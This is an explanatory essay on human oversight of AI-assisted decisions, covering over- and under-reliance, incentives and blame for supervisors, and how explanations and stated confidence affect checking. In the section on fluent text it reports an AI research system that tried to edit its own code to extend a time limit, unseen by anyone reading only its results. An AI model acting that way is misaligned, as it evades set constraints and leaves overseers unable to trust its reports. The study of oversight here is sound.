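People who commit to an answer first can still give it up too easily when the decision is hard. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, tested this on 34 people with no special expertise. Participants had six seconds to choose which of four objects a blurred or noisy picture showed. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and chose again.

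Zhang and colleagues recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes instead of asking people how hard each picture was. As a task gets more demanding, one type of brain wave at the front of the head tends to strengthen, and another type further back tends to weaken. The researchers used the ratio of the two to sort each person's decisions into low and high mental workload.

When workload was high, the odds that a person would resist a wrong suggestion were about a tenth as high as when it was low. A person who resisted 80% of wrong suggestions on easy pictures (odds of four to one), for example, would resist only about 29% on hard ones. Participants were no better at accepting correct suggestions on the hard pictures, so they had not simply decided to trust the AI when in doubt. That would have made them accept more of both correct and wrong suggestions.

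The measure probably exaggerates the change. When a person's first answer was wrong, the researchers counted a switch to a different wrong answer from the AI as over-reliance, but they excluded cases where the person kept their own wrong answer. Both situations are more common with hard pictures, so the score for resisting bad advice would fall somewhat even if people were just as willing to switch.

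The workload in this experiment also came from the pictures, so the result does not show that a supervisor who is busy with other things will accept more bad advice on an easy case.

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, report that two studies with different methods and tasks both found that people over-relied on AI much more when decisions were difficult. They argue that a recommendation alone does little to help people understand the problem, so people who are unsure have little else to go on. In another of their studies, over-reliance grew even when people used the AI only in short sessions spread over a longer period, so tiredness is unlikely to explain it.

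They also interviewed airline pilots about AI in the cockpit. The pilots said they would not trust it blindly, but they also rejected having to review every recommendation. They worried that an AI that could not cope with a complex situation would become a burden just when they were busiest. Avoiding both blind trust and constant review seems hard with an AI that only gives recommendations, because pilots can't tell a wrong recommendation from a right one without reviewing it.

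### Rejecting good advice

Doctors can also take too little notice of an AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six written cases of a suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection, saw a test result and estimated it again. For some, the result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test they use routinely. For others, it came from an AI tool the researchers had invented. Both tests had the same stated accuracy, detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one.

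Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. About a third hardly responded to the AI. These physicians resembled the others in their prescribing and other clinical practice, but their clinics used less technology.

The physicians who used the AI often misjudged how informative its result was. If the probability of infection is 50% beforehand, a positive result from either test should raise it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%, and a negative result should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. A negative result is therefore more informative than a positive one. Physicians allowed for this with the dipstick, but they treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative. They were then more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

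Some of the physicians' caution may have been sensible. The AI based its predictions partly on the patient's medical history, and the written case already listed other illnesses and current prescriptions. A doctor who had taken those into account might reasonably discount the prediction to avoid counting them twice. But the physicians did not apply this reasoning consistently. When the researchers told them that the AI's result already incorporated the dipstick, they still treated the two as separate evidence.

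Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of what they had seen. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but more background information about the patient did.

Too much and too little reliance need opposite corrections. A warning to be sceptical would presumably help a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear, but it would lead the Danish doctors, who already under-use a valid test, to use it even less.

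### Is following bad advice a special bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu ask whether following bad advice reflects a special bias or just the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will often reach the wrong diagnosis, and most people would blame the result. If an AI's wrong suggestion has the same effect, a drop in accuracy does not by itself show a flaw in the doctor's reasoning.

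In the heart-sound trial, ordinary reasoning about accuracy could lead participants to follow wrong suggestions. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, as the instructions implied. When the two disagree, the odds that the participant is right are (0.80 × 0.04) to (0.20 × 0.96), or 1 to 6, which is a probability of one in seven. A participant who wants to be right should therefore follow the AI, even though this means making an error whenever the AI is wrong.

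Under the same assumptions, trusting the AI at the start was reasonable, but failing to revise that trust is harder to defend. If the AI were 96% accurate, participants would expect to disagree with it on about two recordings in every ten. In the last block, where the AI was wrong every time, they would disagree on about eight. Participants in the judgement-first group had just recorded their own answers and could have noticed the change, yet only a third of them said they had seen any decline, even when the researchers asked.

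Researchers can test whether a suggestion sways people more when it comes from an AI by giving them the same wrong suggestion under different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

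The suggested mark was always three points off. When it was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap between the two labels was 0.30 points, or about 22% of the 1.39-point average. When the suggestion was too lenient, teachers' marks were an average of just under two points from the fair mark with either label, and the difference between labels was not statistically significant.

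The AI label added to the error only for harsh marks. Most of the remaining error was there even when the suggestion came from a colleague. This supports the ordinary explanation in one sense, because a wrong mark from a person had nearly as much influence. Anchoring may be a common human failing, but the teachers had little reason to rely on anyone's suggestion, because they could work out the fair mark from the list in front of them.

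Goulas and colleagues did not include teachers who saw no suggested mark. Some teachers may have had their own views on what the work deserved, such as not wanting to give a child 2 out of 10. The experiment isolates the effect of the label, but the total effect of seeing a suggested mark remains unknown.

Their explanation for the effect is also less certain than the effect. They attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, whether the graders were harsh or lenient. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

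In the 2021 experiment *Do as AI say*, physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses worse under both labels. The physicians saw only eight cases, on a website, and many were relatively inexperienced.

On this evidence, seeing a wrong answer affects people more than whether it is labeled "AI". A second human reader who sees the first reader's conclusion is probably influenced in much the same way. AI may still do more damage in practice, because a system can repeat the same error across thousands of cases, while different colleagues tend to make different errors.

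### Do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

An organisation could avoid both kinds of error by using only the person or only the AI, whichever is more accurate. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments to see whether combining the two works better. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining them tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

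The earlier example of a doctor who is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases also shows why it is hard for a person to improve on a good AI. The accuracy of the final decisions depends on how often the person chooses the right answer when the two disagree. The table adds a weaker and a stronger AI to the 90% accurate one in that example, still with independent errors.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | AI right in | Disagreements the person must resolve correctly to beat the AI |
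|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 16 | more than 50% |
| 90% | 26 | 18 | more than 69% |
| 98% | 21.2 | 19.6 | more than 92% |

To get more decisions right than the AI would alone, a person who is as accurate as the AI only has to settle their disagreements better than by guessing. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the person must settle more than nine in ten disagreements correctly, nearly always in the AI's favour.

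The picture experiment fits this pattern. On the easy pictures, people and the AI were each right roughly 80% of the time, and together they were more accurate than either alone. On the hard ones, people were much less accurate than the AI, and the two together were less accurate than the AI alone.

In the heart-sound trial, participants with AI help did not outperform both the AI alone and unaided people in any block. At first the AI was right 90% of the time and assisted participants 81%. Later, when the AI was failing, assisted participants' answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the judgement-first group's unaided answers. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: a person working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did not meet the first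 standard while the AI was accurate, or the second once it was failing.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored about 90%, 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it. The physicians' main problem here was evidently failing to use good answers available to them.

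Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of assessing whether published findings in quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance did better than AI-led teams, but no better than human-only teams.

People and AI together did beat either alone in the 2025 study in which people chose from an AI's shortlist. In the Swedish screening trial, the combination did better than double reading, but no group had the AI decide alone, so we can't tell whether the combination beat the AI.

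Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and an organisation may reasonably accept less if its supervisors stop the most harmful errors. But it needs evidence that they do, and the heart-sound trial gives little reason to assume it.

Agarwal and colleagues instead conclude from their radiologists' mistakes that, unless people can learn to combine their own evidence with the AI's properly, it is usually better to give each case to a person or the AI alone than to a person with AI help. People would then not have to weigh suggestions, but this approach, like the Swedish arrangement, needs a reliable way to sort the cases.

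## Pay, workload, authority and blame

A supervisor who could find an error may still have no good reason to look for it. Every check takes effort, but only the few that find an error bring any benefit, often to someone else. Employers influence the decision to check through pay, the time they allow for each case, and how they treat people who override the system or miss an error.

### What a check is worth to the supervisor

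Let *c* be the effort of a check, expressed in money, *e* the share of suggestions that are wrong, *q* the chance that a check finds an error when there is one, and *w* the reward for finding it. A supervisor who cares only about pay and effort will check if

*e* × *q* × *w* ≥ *c*.

Suppose a check takes effort the supervisor values at £2 and finds 80% of errors. If 1% of suggestions are wrong, the reward for finding an error must be at least £2 / (0.01 × 0.8) = £250 to make checking worthwhile. If the system improves until only 0.1% are wrong, the reward must be at least £2,500 for the same check.

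Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a Wharton summary, a rational manager may respond by delaying a better system, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The last choice can lead to fewer wrong decisions. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and a supervisor catches 80% of its errors, 1% of final decisions are wrong, compared with 2% for a system that is wrong 2% of the time and that nobody checks.

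The cost to the employer depends on what it pays for. If it pays a fixed sum for every correct final decision and the AI's error rate is 1%, a supervisor who never checks is paid in 99% of cases, and one who always checks is paid in 99.8%. Checking therefore raises the supervisor's expected pay by only 0.8% of the fixed sum, so the sum must be £250 to cover £2 of effort. The employer then pays about £250 per case to get that effort.

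Paying only for real errors that the supervisor finds is much cheaper. The £250 is then due in 0.8% of cases, and at the lower error rate the £2,500 is due in 0.08% of cases, so both average £2 per case. But someone has to confirm that each reported error is real. The supervisor must also work for long periods without a reward. At 40 cases a day, the £2,500 would arrive about once every six weeks on average, and most people would want extra pay for such an irregular income.

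Making checks easier also reduces the reward needed, as Cachon suggests in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Halving the effort halves the reward needed, and predictable errors reduce it even more. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of cases, the error rate in those cases is 10%, and a reward of £25 is enough.

Human supervisors may not follow this formula. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested similar predictions on an AI model that reviewed other AI models' drafts. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in nearly every review, and it switched between the two near the break-even point, as the formula predicts. The experiment did not test people, though. Many people check because they take pride in their work or worry about whoever the decision affects.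 Such motives lower the reward an employer has to offer, but nobody has measured by how much, or whether they last through a thousand correct suggestions.

### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends from a fixed sum per correct decision to any payment based only on the accuracy of the supervisor's final answers, including random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Under a fixed sum per correct answer, the cost of keeping people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. Under more elaborate rules, for people who don't mind risk, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*e*. When the error rate *e* falls from 1% to 0.1%, the minimum cost rises tenfold under the fixed sum and by half under the more elaborate rules.

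The proof of the second result assumes a single payment rule for every error rate. An employer who knows the rate could, in theory, pay less. Suppose the rate is 0.1% and the employer pays a bonus for each batch of 1,000 decisions without a mistake. The chance of a perfect batch is about 37% if the supervisor never checks and 82% if they always do. A bonus of about £4,430 is then enough to cover the £2,000 of effort, and the average payment is about £3.60 per case instead of £2,500. But the employer would have to know that all 1,000 decisions were right, which usually means checking them.

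Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately make the AI's suggestion wrong in a random share of cases and pay a bonus whenever the supervisor corrects one of these planted errors. The employer already knows the right answer in those cases, so it does not have to investigate the rest. A supervisor who can't tell which errors are planted has a reason to check every case, however reliable the AI is.

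If the employer plants errors in 5% of cases, the bonus in the example must be 2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = £50, whatever the AI's own error rate. An employer who also paid for real errors could offer a slightly smaller bonus, because the supervisor would have more errors to find.

| What the employer pays for | Reward needed at 1% errors | Reward needed at 0.1% errors | Average payment per case |
|---|---|---|---|
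| Each correct final decision | £250 | £2,500 | About £250 or £2,500 |
| Each real error found | £250 | £2,500 | £2 |
| Each planted error found | £50 | £50 | £2 |
| Each planted or real error found | £42 | £49 | £2 |

Planting errors gives the supervisor a reason to check, but it doesn't make each check more likely to find a real error. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 have planted errors, and the employer pays about £2,000 in bonuses. At a 1% error rate, the supervisor catches between seven and eight real errors, at about £260 each. At 0.1%, the supervisor catches fewer than one on average, at about £2,600 per real error caught. If a missed error does £500 of harm, paying for full checking is worthwhile at the 1% error rate but not at 0.1%.

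The method depends on supervisors not recognising the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make them. The employer can alter correct suggestions, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave a recognisable pattern, or reuse past AI mistakes that people corrected, which look natural but may be scarce. If supervisors recognise only some of the planted errors, the incentive weakens, but a larger bonus can make up for it. For example, if they can judge that an ordinary-looking case has only a 4% chance of being planted, the bonus must rise from £50 to £62.50. If they recognise every planted error, no bonus will make them check the other cases.

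Yin and colleagues simulated people labelling existing data, including a survey of American voters and a set of proteins, and assumed that these people would respond to bonuses much as the theory predicts. Their method, which also chose which items to label, needed about 70% to 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same statistical precision. It still did better when the simulated people responded less strongly to bonuses than the employer expected. The savings depend on people responding to the bonuses, which the experiments did not test because no human reviewers took part.

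The theory also assumes that reviewers are all alike and know the AI's error rate, the bonus and the share of planted cases. Data labelling suits the method because the researchers can throw away the planted cases. A welfare office that planted errors would have to stop any that its staff missed from reaching a household.

### When careful work no longer pays

An employer may also respond to AI by no longer asking for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can either work carefully and always succeed or do a passable job and succeed only sometimes. The employer sees the result but not the effort, and cannot fine the worker for failing.

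Suppose careful work takes £10 worth of effort and always succeeds, while passable work takes £6 worth and succeeds 80% of the time. The employer must pay at least 4 / (1 − 0.8) = £20 for a success to make the extra £4 of effort worthwhile. An AI then reduces the effort of careful work to £8 and of passable work to £2, because a worker doing passable work can submit most of what the AI produces. If the success rates stay the same, the difference of £6 means the employer must now pay at least £30 for a success, even though careful work takes less effort than before.

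If a success is worth £50 to the employer, and the worker could be £5 better off in another job than with no job, the employer prefers passable work once the AI is introduced. Before the AI, the employer made £30 from careful work and £29 from passable work. With the AI, it makes £20 from careful work and £33 from passable work. After allowing for effort, the worker's gain falls from £10 to £5. Their combined gain falls from £40 to £38, even though both kinds of work have become easier.

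I invented these figures, and the result depends on AI saving more effort on passable work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies of writing and customer support. It seems even safer for supervision, where passable work can mean pressing "approve".

The interests of workers and their organisation need not diverge like this. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, giving a worker access to AI never makes the outcome worse for the organisation if both place the same value on success, failure and effort. An employer that judges staff only by how many files they finish leads them to value these things differently than it does.

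### Reviews that last seconds

Supervisors who want to check may not have the time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds this limit to Bastani and Cachon's argument and gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, for example from 20 out of 1,000 applications to 30 out of 3,000.

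Cigna, an American health insurer, is a disputed example of how a heavy caseload can weaken review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that a Cigna computer system checked whether the company accepted the tests and treatments on each claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

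At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. A company that expects its doctors to finish in 100 hours limits how closely they can review each case, regardless of its policy on medical review.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. It also said that the review happens after the patient has received care, so a denial does not prevent treatment. That is fair, though the patient may still be left with the bill. Cigna's description of the system suggests that the decision is a simple match between codes. If so, the computer has made the decision, and a doctor's signature only makes it look like medical judgement. A decision that does need medical judgement would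 take a doctor longer than 1.2 seconds.

### Permission to disagree

Staff in Poland's employment offices hardly ever used their formal right to override the program that profiled job seekers. The program used people's answers to set questions to assign them one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The program put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

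The third profile offered the least help. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Staff changed fewer than one profile in 100. They lacked time and feared repercussions from their superiors, and the rules made a profile difficult to change.

Staff would probably have overridden the profiles more often if they had felt free to, given their low opinion of the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. These figures don't show how many overrides there should have been, because people can find a tool useless without thinking that its answers are wrong. The low override rate could also mean that the profiles were good.

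A penalty for overriding reduces the incentive to check. If the supervisor weighs the trouble caused by an override at *k*, a check is worthwhile only if *e* × *q* × (*w* − *k*) is at least *c*. When *k* is larger than *w*, a supervisor who thinks only of these consequences won't check, however many errors the system makes, because correcting an error would bring them more trouble than benefit.

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed much of the human checking. It took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the scheme treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when they were on benefits and earned nothing.

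Before Robodebt, officials often asked employers for pay slips, which would show that the average was wrong. Under the scheme, the department largely left recipients to prove the error, sometimes years after they had left the job. Staff who did handle cases also had volume targets to meet. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and a Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that it was neither fair nor legal.

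The averaging was wrong in principle for anyone whose income varied. Better-motivated staff could have stopped some of these notices, but they would have been correcting the same mistake each time, without the authority to correct the method.

### What 1,411 professionals did with biased advice

Staff may also leave a suggestion uncorrected because they think it serves their employer. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each choose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

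The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals had no AI. The others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

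The professionals followed the two AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair. Even when an AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

The generic AI still influenced who got the job or loan, making the professionals less likely to choose Italians and more likely to choose men. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic AI turned this into a preference for men, while the main text of the longer report describes it as reducing the bias against men. If the longer report is right, two opposite biases partly cancelled out by chance, not because of supervision.

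The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. Supervisors can therefore undo some of the fairness that designers build into a system.

The evidence that staff put their employer first comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing the company's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one German participant said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

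Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is. Participants in the experiment had no employer to obey, but their pay depended on performance, regardless of fairness. In the formula, the reward for correcting a discriminatory suggestion was therefore zero, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if their employer paid or praised them for such corrections.

### Who takes the blame

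When a system fails, the person who was supposed to supervise it is easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Ben Green has made a related criticism of laws that rely on human oversight.

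A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her at night as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Some months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

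Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The safety board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors.

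The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The driver had a working brake and steering wheel, and streaming a programme is different from losing focus on a long, uneventful watch, as anyone might. The criminal courts dealt only with the driver's share of the blame, although Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly and had removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

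There are good reasons to hold supervisors responsible too, if they could have prevented the harm. Someone harmed by a decision needs a person who can explain it, and a doctor's signature means little if the doctor can always say the computer decided.

Holding people responsible for missed errors can also make them check when a bonus would be too expensive. The arithmetic is the same for penalising a missed error as for rewarding a found one, so at a 0.1% error rate the penalty must feel as bad as losing £2,500. Losing a job or a professional licence is much worse than that, and the threat doesn't raise the employer's wage bill unless staff demand more pay for the risk. But the threat works only if missed errors are discovered, and it doesn't give more time to a doctor who has only 1.2 seconds to check.

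Badly designed penalties can make supervision worse. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 60% chance that a suggestion is wrong, but expects twice as much blame for a mistaken override as for a mistaken approval. The expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for approving and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding. To minimise blame, the supervisor approves a suggestion that is probably wrong, and will override only when more than two-thirds sure that a suggestion is wrong. Polish job-centre staff who feared their superiors' reaction to an override faced a similar imbalance in blame.

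The person supervising the AI and their employer can both be to blame for the same mistake. A merit worker who has ten minutes and a pay slip to check, but approves the case without opening it, should answer for the mistake. If the office allows only ten seconds, whoever set that limit bears most of the responsibility.

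## How the AI's own output makes checking easier or harder

Even a supervisor with enough time, the authority to override and a good reason to check depends on what the system shows them. Its output is usually the first evidence they see and often the only evidence they read. The output's wording, stated confidence, explanation, length and omissions all affect how much work it takes to check whether it is right.

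### Fluent text

Good writing by a human author is weak evidence of care. Suppose 60% of correct reports read well, but only 30% of wrong ones do. If four in five reports are correct, the odds that a report is correct are four to one, and they rise to eight to one if it reads well. A language model writes about equally well whether it is right or wrong, so good prose leaves the odds at four to one.

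People may take an AI's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy, as ChatGPT users did in studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite. A citation helps only if someone opens it, because until then an invented reference looks just like a real one.

Experienced developers who supervise coding agents use similar shortcuts. They treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but a plan can't show what happened afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system that Sakana AI built to carry out research by itself. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results would not have known that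 it had tried this.

### Stated confidence

A system can also show how likely each suggestion is to be right. The system is "calibrated" if these figures are accurate, so that about 80 of every 100 suggestions marked 80% are correct.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. It is right in 99% of 800 routine cases (8 errors) and 79% of 200 difficult ones (42 errors). The table compares three systems that make the same errors but differ in how they display confidence. The supervisor has time to check 200 cases and picks the ones with the lowest displayed confidence.

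| System | Confidence in routine cases | Confidence in difficult cases | Errors the supervisor expects in the 200 | Errors actually there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 79% | 42 | 42 |
| B | 95% | 95% | 10 | 10 |
| C | 99% | 95% | 10 | 42 |

System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the supervisor choose which cases to check, so they check 200 at random. Calibration helps direct attention only if the figures also separate easy cases from hard ones.

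System C is overconfident about the 200 difficult cases, but the supervisor can still use its confidence figures to identify them. The overconfidence is harmful when the supervisor uses the figure to decide whether to check at all. In an earlier example from Boyacı and colleagues' model, a person stopped inspecting once they were more than about 88% sure. That person would inspect all 200 difficult cases from System A and none from System C.

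Language models also sometimes answer without a good basis. To measure this, the testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often it guessed instead of declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

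If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% also gives about 24 wrong answers, so about 28% of its answers are wrong. The one with a rate of 4% gives fewer than two wrong answers, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. The rate does not measure overall accuracy, since a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on, and a model that is willing to guess will sometimes be right. It still matters to a supervisor, who can see that a question needs a person when the model declines to answer, but not when it guesses wrong.

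### Explanations that shorten the check

Many experiments have found that explanations do not stop people from accepting wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists a figure for each ingredient, a person checking the total has to estimate the calories in every ingredient.

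Five studies with 731 people tested this idea. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take real effort to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall.

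The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the route as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), which contains the same information but is slow to follow across a maze. They accepted wrong exits about as often as participants who got no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

The blue line worked because the researchers already knew where the AI had gone wrong. A real system that could mark its own errors as reliably could also correct them. The drawn routes also made checking unusually easy, because every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that exposed the error, whereas real explanations can look sound and still support a wrong answer.

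Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Whether it faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer matters much less for a single decision. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to discover that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

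Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. By their account, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did better than either alone even when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The maze studies are a better test, because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance.

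Checking an AI's answers can improve accuracy even when the AI is usually wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI labels pictures correctly only 10% of the time, but people can always tell whether its label is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the correct labels and decide the rest unaided, reaching 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 82%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 96%. Both figures assume that the AI is no less likely to be right on the pictures that the person finds hard, and they leave out the time spent on labels the person rejects.

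Many suggestions are claims that one option is better than the others, and evidence about that option alone can't establish this. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks which of three exits has the shortest route and draws only that route. A person can confirm that the route is open but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the best route to each exit would solve the problem, though they did not test it. Similarly, if a hiring tool explains only why its first choice is good, a person can't tell from the explanation whether another candidate is better.

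An explanation can also show that the AI's reasoning is faulty, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. The diagnosis may still be right, though, and the doctor has to work through the case from scratch to find out. And no explanation can show whether a forecast, such as a reoffending score, is correct.

### Five diagnoses or one chain of reasoning

Language models can write an explanation for almost anything, in whatever format the user asks for. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing formats with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI output. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain diagnosis,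 a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group's, 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this.

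| What the radiologists saw | Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% |

The list did badly, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options gives readers a false sense that the list is complete, so they stop looking for others. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain answer. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time. They may have recognised the right answer from the scan, but they don't seem to have relied heavily on the reasoning to check it.

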